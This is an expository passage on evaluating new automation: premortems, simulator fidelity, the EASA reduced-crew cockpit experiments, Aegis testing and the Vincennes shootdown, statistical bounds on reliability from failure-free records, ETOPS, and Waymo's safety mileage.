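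### A test with real launches

A decisive test of premortems for new automation would compare the risks participants list with what happens after launch. For each launch, researchers could recruit two groups with the same mix of operators and designers and randomly assign one to hold a premortem. The other group would spend just as long listing what might go wrong.

Neither group should advise the company, because a warning that prevented a failure would look like a false alarm. The researchers would keep both lists sealed, but an independent reviewer would warn the company about any listed risk that threatened lives. The researchers would count those warnings separately.

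After a year, judges who did not know how each list was produced would compare the lists with the company's failure records. They would calculate the share of failures that appeared on each list and the share of listed risks that occurred. Before and after the exercise, both groups could also estimate the probability of a serious failure in the first year, to show whether the premortem moved estimates in the right direction.

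Testing whether premortems outperform ordinary lists would take many launches. Suppose people foresee 40% of failures with ordinary lists and 52% with premortems, the 30% improvement that Klein promised in his article. On simple assumptions, researchers would need about 270 distinct failures for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten failures per launch, that would take 27 launches, about twice as many as Waymo had made by September 2026.

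A company expanding city by city could start smaller by holding a premortem before each opening, keeping the original list of risks, and comparing it with the incident log a year later. Without a comparison group, the company would not learn whether another method would have done better. But before opening in the next city, it would learn which kinds of failure its own people tend to miss.

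## How far can simulation replace operating experience?

A company can check its premortem against an incident log only after the service opens. A simulator can provide some of that feedback earlier. Operators work a shift in a simulation of the planned control room, where their mistakes hurt nobody and they see the results within minutes. In a tabletop discussion of a future incident, people can only argue about what the results would be.

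Experts who judge unbuilt automation have never practised with it, and simulation should help with this basic weakness. But they practise with a model, and its builders had to guess at some of the things the company wants to find out.

### Three kinds of simulation

In a *software-only simulation*, a computer represents everything, including the people. Suppose a remote assistance centre has ten operators who need two minutes per request, so they can answer 300 an hour. If a power cut produces 450 requests in an hour, 150 are still waiting at the end. A computer can easily repeat this for thousands of imaginary evenings. But if the operators slow down to three minutes under pressure, they answer only 200 requests and leave 250 waiting. The programmer has to supply the operators' speed, and a wrong figure makes the backlog wrong every evening. The 2020 staffing model for remote drivers depended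 on assumptions like these, and Waymo later needed far more people than the model predicted.

In a *human-in-the-loop simulation*, real operators work with a simulated version of the future system. Researchers can measure how long people take instead of assuming it, and they can see people do things that no programmer would have included. These simulations are much slower to run, though, and a team that needs a day for each crew may test only ten crews.

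In the third kind, which researchers call a *Wizard of Oz* trial, a hidden person plays the machine. Before writing any software, a robotaxi company could put an engineer in the next room to send requests and respond to instructions as the car would. This lets the company test behaviour that it does not yet know how to build. But the engineer may understand what an operator meant by an ambiguous instruction, when real software might follow it literally or reject it. The trial could therefore easily miss the brittleness that caused trouble with Patriot.

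### How realistic does a simulator need to be?

*Physical fidelity* is how closely a simulator looks, sounds and moves like the real workplace. *Functional fidelity* is how closely it responds like the real system, so that the same command has the same effect after the same delay. *Psychological fidelity* is how closely people using it think, feel and decide as they would at work.

Physical fidelity may be the least important part of a simulation, though visitors notice it first. A company could copy its future control room exactly and still learn nothing about backlogs if the requests arrive one at a time. It would learn more from a plain map with forty dots and a realistic burst of requests.

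The kind of realism a simulation needs depends on the question it is meant to answer. An operator who has to judge a gap in traffic needs an accurate picture with the real video delay, while one who has to decide which car to help first may not. Halldale's *EASA Announces 'The Most Significant Evolution of Flight Simulation Qualification in Europe'* (2026) describes new European standards for pilot training that match the simulator to the training task.

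### Watching instead of controlling

Under the free flight proposals, pilots would have chosen their own routes while air traffic controllers mostly watched. The controllers who discussed this over a still radar picture could not tell how quickly they would notice two aircraft on converging paths. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* summarises a 2001 experiment in which Metzger and Parasuraman measured this.

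Fourteen certified controllers took part, or 18 by some accounts. Each worked as an active controller and as a monitor, in both moderate traffic (11 aircraft on average) and heavy traffic (17). Active controllers had to spot potential conflicts and resolve them by instructing the aircraft, while monitors only clicked a button when they saw one. The researchers used the same traffic for both roles but changed the call signs, routes and sector boundaries so that controllers would not recognise it.

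Controllers missed about 65% of the conflicts in heavy traffic and 15% in moderate traffic, with no significant difference between active controllers and monitors. Active controllers reported conflicts earlier, 251 seconds ahead on average compared with 197 seconds for monitors. The difference came from heavy traffic, where monitors took almost two minutes longer, while in moderate traffic they were no slower.

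A controller who had tried monitoring only in light traffic could have honestly recommended it. Controllers would not have noticed a problem from their workload either, because they rated it about the same whether they were monitoring or actively controlling traffic. Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that active controllers could keep track of the traffic more easily but also had to resolve conflicts.

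This is good evidence that passive monitoring can delay detection when traffic is heavy, which is when free flight was supposed to help. It is weaker evidence of how long the delay would be. The controllers were new to airspace without fixed routes and might have improved with practice. Missed conflicts also have no detection time, so the detection times for heavy traffic presumably come from the minority of conflicts that controllers noticed. The 65% miss rate shouldn't be expected in real operations, because the researchers had packed the traffic with conflicts.

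### One pilot at the controls

There is now a similar dispute about airliner cockpits. European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners, and on long flights airlines add a third or fourth so that pilots can take turns to sleep. Under *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), an airline could carry only two pilots, and one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. Under *single-pilot operations*, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

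According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of eMCO. Manufacturers argue that today's cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of the cruise, and Airbus adds that crews could organise their rest better. As a precedent, European guidance already lets one pilot take a *controlled rest* of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit while the other flies. Manufacturers know their aircraft's systems very well, but they also have a financial interest in selling them.

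Pilots' organisations want to keep two pilots at the controls. The European pilots' association (ECA) objects to removing highly qualified safety professionals from the flight deck and regards single-pilot flight as the industry's next intended step. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union ALPA, says that two pilots check each other's work, share the load when things go wrong, and can take over if one is incapacitated. Pilots have experience of these situations, but they also have a stake in how many pilots airlines employ.

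Neither the manufacturers nor the pilots have operated a large airliner under eMCO. The manufacturers are extrapolating from their knowledge of the aircraft, and the pilots from their experience of the two-person cockpit.

### The experiments in Munich and Braunschweig

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The centres reviewed research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the experiment in Munich, and *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the one in Braunschweig.

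| | Munich | Braunschweig |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft | Airbus A350 | Airbus A320 |
| Crews | 9 | 5 |
| Resting pilot | Captain | First officer |
| How that pilot spent the rest | In a briefing room or coffee bar | Mostly asleep in the cockpit seat |
| Other pilot's time alone before the call to return | About 10 to 40 minutes | About 67 minutes if cut short, 130 minutes if not |
| Events | A sick passenger; a double hydraulic failure | An airport closure, then an engine fire |

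In Munich, each crew flew both scenarios. A clear rule covered the hydraulic failure, and every pilot flying alone called the captain back within a few minutes. The passenger's illness was deliberately ambiguous, getting worse, then better, then worse again. Four pilots called the captain after the first or second report from the cabin, while five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing.

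In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying began a diversion before the captain was ready to take part, and in four of these the crew later changed the destination. One pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and realized the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because doing so triggered a second warning.

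The procedures also said a returning captain could watch but not act for 15 minutes. People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called *sleep inertia*. Captains broke this rule in 11 of the 18 runs, typically by helping with calculations or joining in decisions. Several pilots called a fixed waiting time artificial and said adrenaline would wake them sooner. But research on sleep inertia suggests that people are poor judges of when they have recovered.

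The Munich simulator was of the highest grade, with a moving cockpit, but its resting captains had been having coffee, not sleeping. For questions about sleep inertia, the reclined seat in Braunschweig was more useful than better motion or graphics.

The Braunschweig pilots arrived at three in the morning after three or four hours of sleep. In two crews, the first officer had the full rest and slept for an average of 99 of the 130 minutes available. In the other three, the researchers cut the rest short and simulated an engine fire about four minutes after the first officer woke. These crews pressed the fire button about as quickly as the others, after 1.0 minutes compared with 0.9. But one of the three first officers felt unfit to act, and the captain had to do both jobs.

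Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that in an emergency the tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. After the airport closed, another slowed down to give the first officer time to wake, and later wondered whether eMCO might encourage unsafe decisions like this.

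Neither experiment included ordinary crews who faced the same events with both pilots at the controls throughout, which limits the comparison EASA wanted. The researchers saw lone pilots get tired and make mistakes, but could not tell how much of this came from being alone. The Braunschweig pilots, for example, would probably have been tired even with a second pilot at the controls.

### What EASA's study concluded

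Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (June 2025) that nobody can currently demonstrate that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots. They were mainly concerned about detecting an incapacitated pilot, replacing the checks that pilots make on each other, and sleep inertia, which can last up to 35 minutes.

This claim is weaker than saying that eMCO is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work. The crews in Munich had tried generic procedures from paper checklists in a current cockpit. A manufacturer could fairly say that EASA had not tested its design, though EASA could reply that the manufacturers had not shown it any designs.

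Pilots had raised the first two concerns without a simulator, and some of the other problems in the final report follow from known physical limits. If a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks, but the planned rest periods last up to two and a half. The simulators were more useful for showing how people treat a new rule, such as the 15-minute wait that most captains did not follow.

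EASA has not approved eMCO. It had planned to decide by 2027 but postponed the decision to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency wants the industry to develop and evaluate a "smart cockpit" before anyone proposes single-pilot operations. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in the cockpit. A smart cockpit would be another new regime, and the 2024 experiments may be of little use in judging it.

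### What simulation leaves out

People in a simulator usually expect something to happen. The Munich pilots knew in advance that events would cut the rest period short. Edwards and Lee interviewed 12 retired air traffic controllers for *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, and the controllers distinguished sharply between problems they expected and problems they did not. Supervisors could start planning for forecast bad weather a day ahead, but controllers had to handle a sudden thunderstorm as it happened. A simulator crew waiting for trouble is closer to the supervisors with a forecast, so it may react better than it would in real operation.

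Simulators also leave out the real consequences of decisions. On a real flight, waking the captain too early could annoy a senior colleague and disrupt the rest schedule, perhaps so much that the crew could not legally reach the destination. Some Munich pilots said they would probably have waited longer in reality, which suggests that the experiment underestimated the delay, though this is only their own forecast. High stress is also hard to produce in a simulator. The Braunschweig researchers were not sure which way this would change the results, since stress can sharpen attention or overwhelm it.

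Researchers also have to simulate rare failures far more often than they occur, because they cannot wait years for a double hydraulic failure. They can then see how crews respond, but not how often the failure will happen in operation. Even the rate of bad responses is hard to estimate from a few crews, as in the Halden study. Showing with 95% confidence that crews respond badly less than once in a thousand runs would take about 3,000 runs without a bad response, or more than eight years at one run a day. The Munich researchers said they were trying to identify possible hazards, not estimate their probability.

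It is easier to simulate an hour of boredom than a year of it. The Braunschweig captains were clearly bored, but they had a questionnaire to fill in every 30 minutes, and some counted down to it. They could not have coffee or snacks, and they called the cabin less often than usual. These differences could have made them more or less tired than on a real flight. The result has some support from outside the simulator, since many pilots in the project's survey said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. But no one in either experiment had months of uneventful flights in which to start assuming that nothing would go wrong, as Patriot crews did before 2003.

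People may also follow the rules less closely over time. In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew its permission for single-pilot flight in some Cessna Citation jets. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that the agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules. A simulator session can show whether pilots can follow a procedure, but it is a poor test of whether they will still follow it years later when nobody is watching.

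A simulation contains only what its builders thought of. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Its designers assumed that pilots would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) compared this assumption with radar recordings of real alerts around Boston. Only 13% of the responses matched it. Most pilots moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and about a quarter moved in the opposite direction. Some of them had probably seen the other aircraft and decided to rely on their own judgment. A software-only simulation that assumed pilots always followed the alerts correctly would have made the system look safer than it was.

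Even a human-in-the-loop simulator can introduce mistakes. In Munich, the device that crews used to calculate landing distances did not receive failure data from the simulated aircraft, so they had to enter it by hand. Three of the nine crews left the engines' reverse thrust out of the calculation, concluded that no nearby runway was long enough, and chose London, about an hour further away, although the aircraft's instruction was to land as soon as possible. The researchers could not tell whether these crews left out reverse thrust as a deliberate safety margin or by oversight. Some real aircraft transfer the failure data automatically, so it is hard to say whether the result reflects the behavior of lone pilots or the design of that device.

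### Checking a simulator against a system that already runs

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), two former heads of weapons testing, argue in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that simulation can make scarce testers and test ranges go further, but that the testing tools also need extensive validation. They note that virtual testing is common in the car industry, but that few defence projects have shown that models can reproduce the conditions of a real operation.

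The most direct way to check a simulator is to use it to predict the results of a procedure that pilots already use. For eMCO, that procedure could be controlled rest, in which one pilot flies alone for up to 45 minutes while the other sleeps, and the woken pilot is supposed to take 20 minutes to recover. Researchers could run controlled rests in the simulator and record how often the pilot flying wakes the other early, and how often the woken pilot starts work too soon. They would record both results before looking at how often the same things happen on real flights.

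Suppose the simulator predicts early waking in 6% of rests on calm nights and 12% on stormy ones, and airline records show 2% and 4%. The simulator's rates are three times too high, but the ratio between them is right. Researchers say such a simulator has *relative validity* but not *absolute validity*. An airline could reasonably use it to choose between two procedures, but not to predict how many flights will have an interrupted rest.

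Matching an existing regime is not quite enough, because builders can adjust a simulator until it reproduces records they have seen. A simulator would be more convincing if it predicted the effect of a change. Researchers could set it up with data from flights with both pilots awake, predict what happens when one takes a controlled rest, and compare the prediction with records they had set aside. A remote assistance company could likewise set up its simulator with data from a fleet of 500 cars, then compare the backlog it predicts for 1,000 cars with the one that later occurred.

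The same check would be useful for results that researchers already treat as the truth. The nuclear study in Halden compared analysts' predictions with what crews did in a simulator, so its conclusions about the analysts depend on how closely those crews resembled crews in a real emergency. For Patriot, test results can be compared with some real behaviour, and by Hawley's account the tests before 2003 produced the same kinds of incident as the war.

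A simulator that passes a check against controlled rest could still fail on eMCO, where the pilot flying is alone about three times as long and may depend on equipment that does not exist yet. The more the new regime differs from the old one, the weaker the evidence from a successful check. At some point the operator has to collect data from the new regime by running a small part of it with real aircraft or cars while people can still step in.

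## What does building and testing in small steps establish?

Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, links a warship's radar, computers and missiles so the crew can track and engage many targets at once. Wayne Meyer, the naval officer who managed its development from 1970, had a rule for the project: "build a little, test a little, learn a lot."

Meyer had seen other projects go wrong. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Aegis BMD*, earlier missile projects had too few tests, each meant to settle too many questions, and needed massive rescue programmes when their parts would not work together. Hodges (2026) explains in *The “Father of Aegis”* that the Navy traditionally developed a system in one long stretch and left testing until the end.

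A small test is easier to learn from. If a missile misses the first time engineers run its radar, guidance program and launcher together, they have to investigate all three and the connections between them. If only the guidance program is new, they can start with that.

### The ship in the cornfield

In 1976 the Navy gave its main contractor, RCA, a contract for a test site on land at Moorestown, New Jersey, which became known as the "ship in the cornfield". The Navy had not yet decided what kind of ship would carry Aegis, so engineers worked with the largest set of equipment that any ship might need and planned to cut it down later. According to The Navalist's *Profound Simplicity, Part I*, naval staff and RCA employees worked together at the site to check the computer programs, work out how the components should connect, and test them. A poster in the project's offices told managers to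 commit resources after a successful test rather than on a set date.

The Navy also tried Aegis at sea on a test ship, USS Norton Sound, and in 1983 it commissioned the first operational Aegis ship, USS Ticonderoga. It has since improved the system in packages, typically every two to four years. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the Aegis missile defence programme, said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that engineers test new software ashore first. They then test the exact configuration each ship will receive, because ships differ in small ways, and finally take the lead ship to sea.

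Engineers can find many faults this way before those faults endanger a ship. But a test can reveal faults only in what it includes, and the Aegis tests left out some conditions a crew would face in combat.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for a fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly measured that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. The crew had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

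In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces part of this mistake to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and remembers screaming at his boss about it, but the display did not show it. Crews in combat had to compare altitudes from different moments, either in their heads or on scratch pads.

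The false report has other possible explanations. Aegis may have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have heard about an aircraft that really was descending. Jaffe's indicator would not have prevented that mistake and might even have made it more convincing. Or someone may have misread the airliner's shrinking distance as its altitude, in which case the indicator could have helped. Jaffe had noticed a real weakness, but we can't be sure that it caused the shootdown.

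The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had also found problems with the testing. It finished its interviews before the shootdown and published its report three weeks afterward, so hindsight had little chance to shape its findings. The Moorestown site was on land and could not fire missiles, and the version of Aegis tested there differed from the one on ships. In tests at sea, crews could work out roughly where and when an attack would come and what type it would be, so they got little practice at deciding whether an aircraft was attacking at all.

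Ding and the Navy's historians disagree about how the Navy developed Aegis. Ding says it used the *waterfall* model, in which developers write a full specification, then design, build and test the system in that order, so operators try it only near the end. Jaffe recalled that RCA sent the Navy a requirements document and got one meeting of a few hours in response. Hodges, writing for the Navy's history office, presents Meyer's method as a break with the waterfall model.

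Both accounts could be right. Engineers could have tested in small steps whether the radar and missiles worked together while designing the displays mostly on paper. Jaffe was also describing the mid-1970s, when the Moorestown site may not have been open yet.

### Early and late feedback

Ding argues that late feedback from operators makes accidents more likely, because by the time they can try the system, changing the basic design is too expensive. The destroyer USS John S. McCain, for example, had touch-screen controls for steering and thrust, which the Navy had modernised without consulting its own human factors experts. In 2017 the crew became confused about which station controlled the propellers, and the ship hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

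Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the United States and its allies and partners flew out more than 120,000 people. The US Air Force planned arrival and departure times with software from Kessel Run, its software unit, whose programmers had worked in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. The airlift needed far more flights than the programmers had planned for, and the software began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours, they had tested several fixes on a separate copy and applied them, with advice from users.

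This is good evidence that programmers who work closely with users can repair software quickly, but weaker evidence that early feedback prevents accidents. The software did fail, and Ding acknowledges that a mistake was likely to result in an aircraft landing in the wrong place, not a shootdown. Ding's other three cases are all accidents that followed late feedback, so they leave out projects that got feedback late and never had an accident.

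### What a quiet record is worth

People come to trust a system when nothing goes wrong, but uneventful use is often too little evidence of reliability to justify that trust. Ten years of silence from a smoke alarm in a hallway shows that it rarely gives false alarms, but not that it would detect a fire. Its owners may still feel surer of it every year. The Patriot's record against Scuds similarly made the US Army more confident in the system, although it was little evidence of how much risk the system posed to friendly aircraft.

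To work out how much trust a quiet record warrants, we need to count the occasions on which the system could have failed. Suppose it has the same chance of failure, p, on each of n independent uses. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
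- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, or one failure in 333 uses. The record does not show that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses on average would still have a 37% chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure.

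*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the company would need about 435 million miles in total.

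Estimating the cars' death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles, to estimate the rate to within 20%. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than human drivers'. A small trial can therefore produce useful numbers for common failures long before it can produce any for rare ones.

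### When the required reliability is out of reach

Some systems have to be so reliable that no practical test could confirm that they are reliable enough. A common requirement for critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how far someone with no prior opinion should trust software that has not failed in testing. On their assumptions, after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. For even odds of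 another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability, but by less and less. Littlewood and Strigini report that as developers tested and repaired a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the software for a long time again.

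Meyer's promise of learning a lot from a little testing is therefore most realistic early in a project, when there are still common faults to find.

Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message was still valid, though no single limit applied to all systems. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but people then had to worry more about whether the test itself was right. Claiming very high reliability before a system has been in use for long still requires strong grounds for confidence besides the test.

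### What expert belief adds

Expert judgment can supply some of that confidence, and *Bayes' rule* gives a way to combine it with test results. Suppose a new system either has no faults or fails once in 1,000 uses. An engineer who has studied the design is 90% sure that it has none. The system then completes 1,000 uses without failing. A faultless system was certain to do so, while a faulty one had a 37% chance, so the engineer's confidence should rise to:

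0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 96%

An engineer who started at 50% should now be about 73% sure. The next table adds a sceptic, a longer test and a rarer fault.

| Confidence before testing | After 1,000 clean uses, if a fault would show once in 1,000 | After 3,000 clean uses, same fault | After 1,000 clean uses, if a fault would show once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 11% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 52% |
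| 90% | 96% | 99% | 91% |

With enough testing, people who started with very different opinions come to agree. But 1,000 uses hardly change anyone's opinion about a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, so an expert's final confidence still depends almost entirely on their original opinion.

The calculation also depends on how accurate the expert's 90% estimate is. If only 60% of the systems that this engineer was 90% sure about turned out to be faultless, an organisation should start from 60%. After 1,000 clean uses, it should then be about 80% sure that the system is faultless, instead of 96%. For most experts on new automation, nobody has recorded how often such estimates turned out to be right.

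### Assuming the worst about the remaining doubt

An expert who is 90% sure that a system meets its safety target has not said how unsafe it might be if it misses the target. Analysts using Bayes' rule usually need a probability for every possible failure rate, so they often use a mathematically convenient curve to supply the probabilities the expert didn't give. This can make the conclusion more optimistic than anything the expert said, especially when the test has few or no failures.

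*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by using only the beliefs the expert can defend. The analyst considers every set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this method to Kalra and Paddock's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They supposed that an expert is 90% sure that a driverless car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths per mile.

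The worst case puts the other 10% on a death rate just above the human one. Such a car would fail the safety test by the smallest possible margin, so clean miles would take the longest to rule it out. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is approximately:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × the chance that a car with the human death rate has no deaths in n miles)

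Confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. But if the expert starts out only 10% sure that the car meets its target, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles.

The method protects against overconfidence in the details that analysts add, but it can't show whether the expert's 90% was justified. If the right figure was 50%, the same formula gives about 270 million miles, and nearly all of the saving in miles disappears. The organisation would still need a good reason for the 90%, such as a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately.

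Once people have died, conservative inference also requires far more driving than a common Bayesian assumption that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. Zhao and colleagues found that after 43 deaths, conservative inference would require about 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below the human one, compared with 6.4 billion under the common assumption. The companies could not realistically drive 79 billion miles in a test, but the difference shows how much the common assumption contributed to the conclusion.

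The quality of the records matters too. A safety monitor in a driverless car can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real hazard. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if the log counts failures without recording their kind, even an analyst who tries to be cautious can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A company running a small trial should therefore record what went wrong in enough detail to answer questions it did not anticipate.

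### When does old evidence still count?

All these calculations assume that the system and its setting stay the same. A company that works in small steps changes one or the other at every step, so it has to decide how much of its earlier record still applies.

Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is moving to another. With the same 90% prior confidence, that record is just enough to support 95% confidence that the car is as safe as a human driver in the first city. The number of further clean miles needed in the second city depends on how sure the expert is that the car will be no more dangerous there:

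- certain: none
- 99% sure: about 19 million
- 80% sure: about 170 million

At 80%, the company would need more miles in the second city than it did in the first. This is because the expert had good reason to believe that the car met its target in the first city but was less sure how the two cities compare, and the method assumes the worst about the remaining 20%.

The new city is therefore a small step only if someone can justify near-certainty that it is no more dangerous. Such near-certainty is hard to justify for software. Engineers can often strengthen a bridge by making a part thicker, but a small change to a program can have a large effect. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs were, and that reliability in one environment could not be used to predict reliability in another.

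Salako and Muhammad describe a method called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a company limits its early operations while it knows little about the risk. If those operations go well, the record supports a somewhat larger next stage. Even when old evidence counts for little, a company may have good reason to start small, because a serious fault in the first stage would harm fewer people than it would in a full fleet.

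### Twin-engine flights over oceans

Aviation regulators took this approach when they let twin-engine airliners fly further from airports. For decades the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, in case they had to reach it on one engine. Under rules known as *ETOPS*, for extended operations, it raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for airlines and aircraft that met stricter requirements. An airline normally had to fly under the 120-minute limit for a year before moving to 180. Some twin-engine aircraft can now fly routes where the nearest suitable airport is more than six hours away on one engine.

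To qualify for 180 minutes, an aircraft type had to have no more than about 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours. At that rate, the chance that the remaining engine would also fail is about 0.004% during a two-hour diversion and 0.006% during a three-hour one. Regulators could therefore calculate much of the added risk before anyone flew the longer routes.

This worked because the earlier flights provided evidence about the engine failure rate, which the safety of the new flights depended on. An engine runs in much the same way whether the nearest airport is one hour away or three, so every hour of ordinary flying helped to estimate that rate. The longer diversion mainly changed the consequences of a failure.

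The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, but a single cause can stop both. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic after mechanics had fitted a mismatched part to one engine. It ran out of fuel and both engines stopped. The pilots glided to the Azores, and everyone survived. Such a mistake would not be evident from a good shutdown rate alone. ETOPS rules also address shared causes, for example by restricting one mechanic from doing the same work on both engines.

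The FAA did not always require experience in service. In 1995 it approved the Boeing 777 for ETOPS flights up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before any airline had carried passengers in it. Boeing and the engine maker had done extensive testing for this purpose, and they could use what the industry had learned from a decade of earlier ETOPS flights. Such a large first step would be much harder to justify for a kind of system with no comparable history.

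### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars now have enough mileage to test some of these ideas. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

This is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than human drivers in these places. The company made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and other researchers can download the data. It also adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Police records miss some human crashes, so the comparison probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

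The evidence is less conclusive for individual cities. Three areas had no crashes with serious injuries, so we can apply the 3/n rule:

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the record clearly supports a lower rate than for human drivers. In Austin it only just does, and Atlanta's perfect record is too short to show this without data from the other cities. Combining cities is reasonable if the cars face similar risks in each, but none of the areas in the data gets much snow. Waymo also combines different versions of the software, because separating them would reduce statistical power.

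The total is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires that no deaths occur over that distance, and it uses a national death rate that covers all kinds of road. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

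### Did the miles reveal the San Francisco backlog?

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver when the power went out in San Francisco in December 2025. Those miles had not shown that a large outage could produce more requests for help than Waymo's staff could answer. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

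One reason is that the safety record counts crashes. A car that stops and blocks the road appears in Waymo's figures only if another vehicle hits it.

The n in the 3/n rule should also have been the number of large outages with a large fleet on the road, not the number of miles, because a backlog forms only when many cars request help at once. Waymo had met few or no such outages. Even the 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed that Saturday were not 7,000 independent trials, because the same outage, software and control centre affected every crossing.

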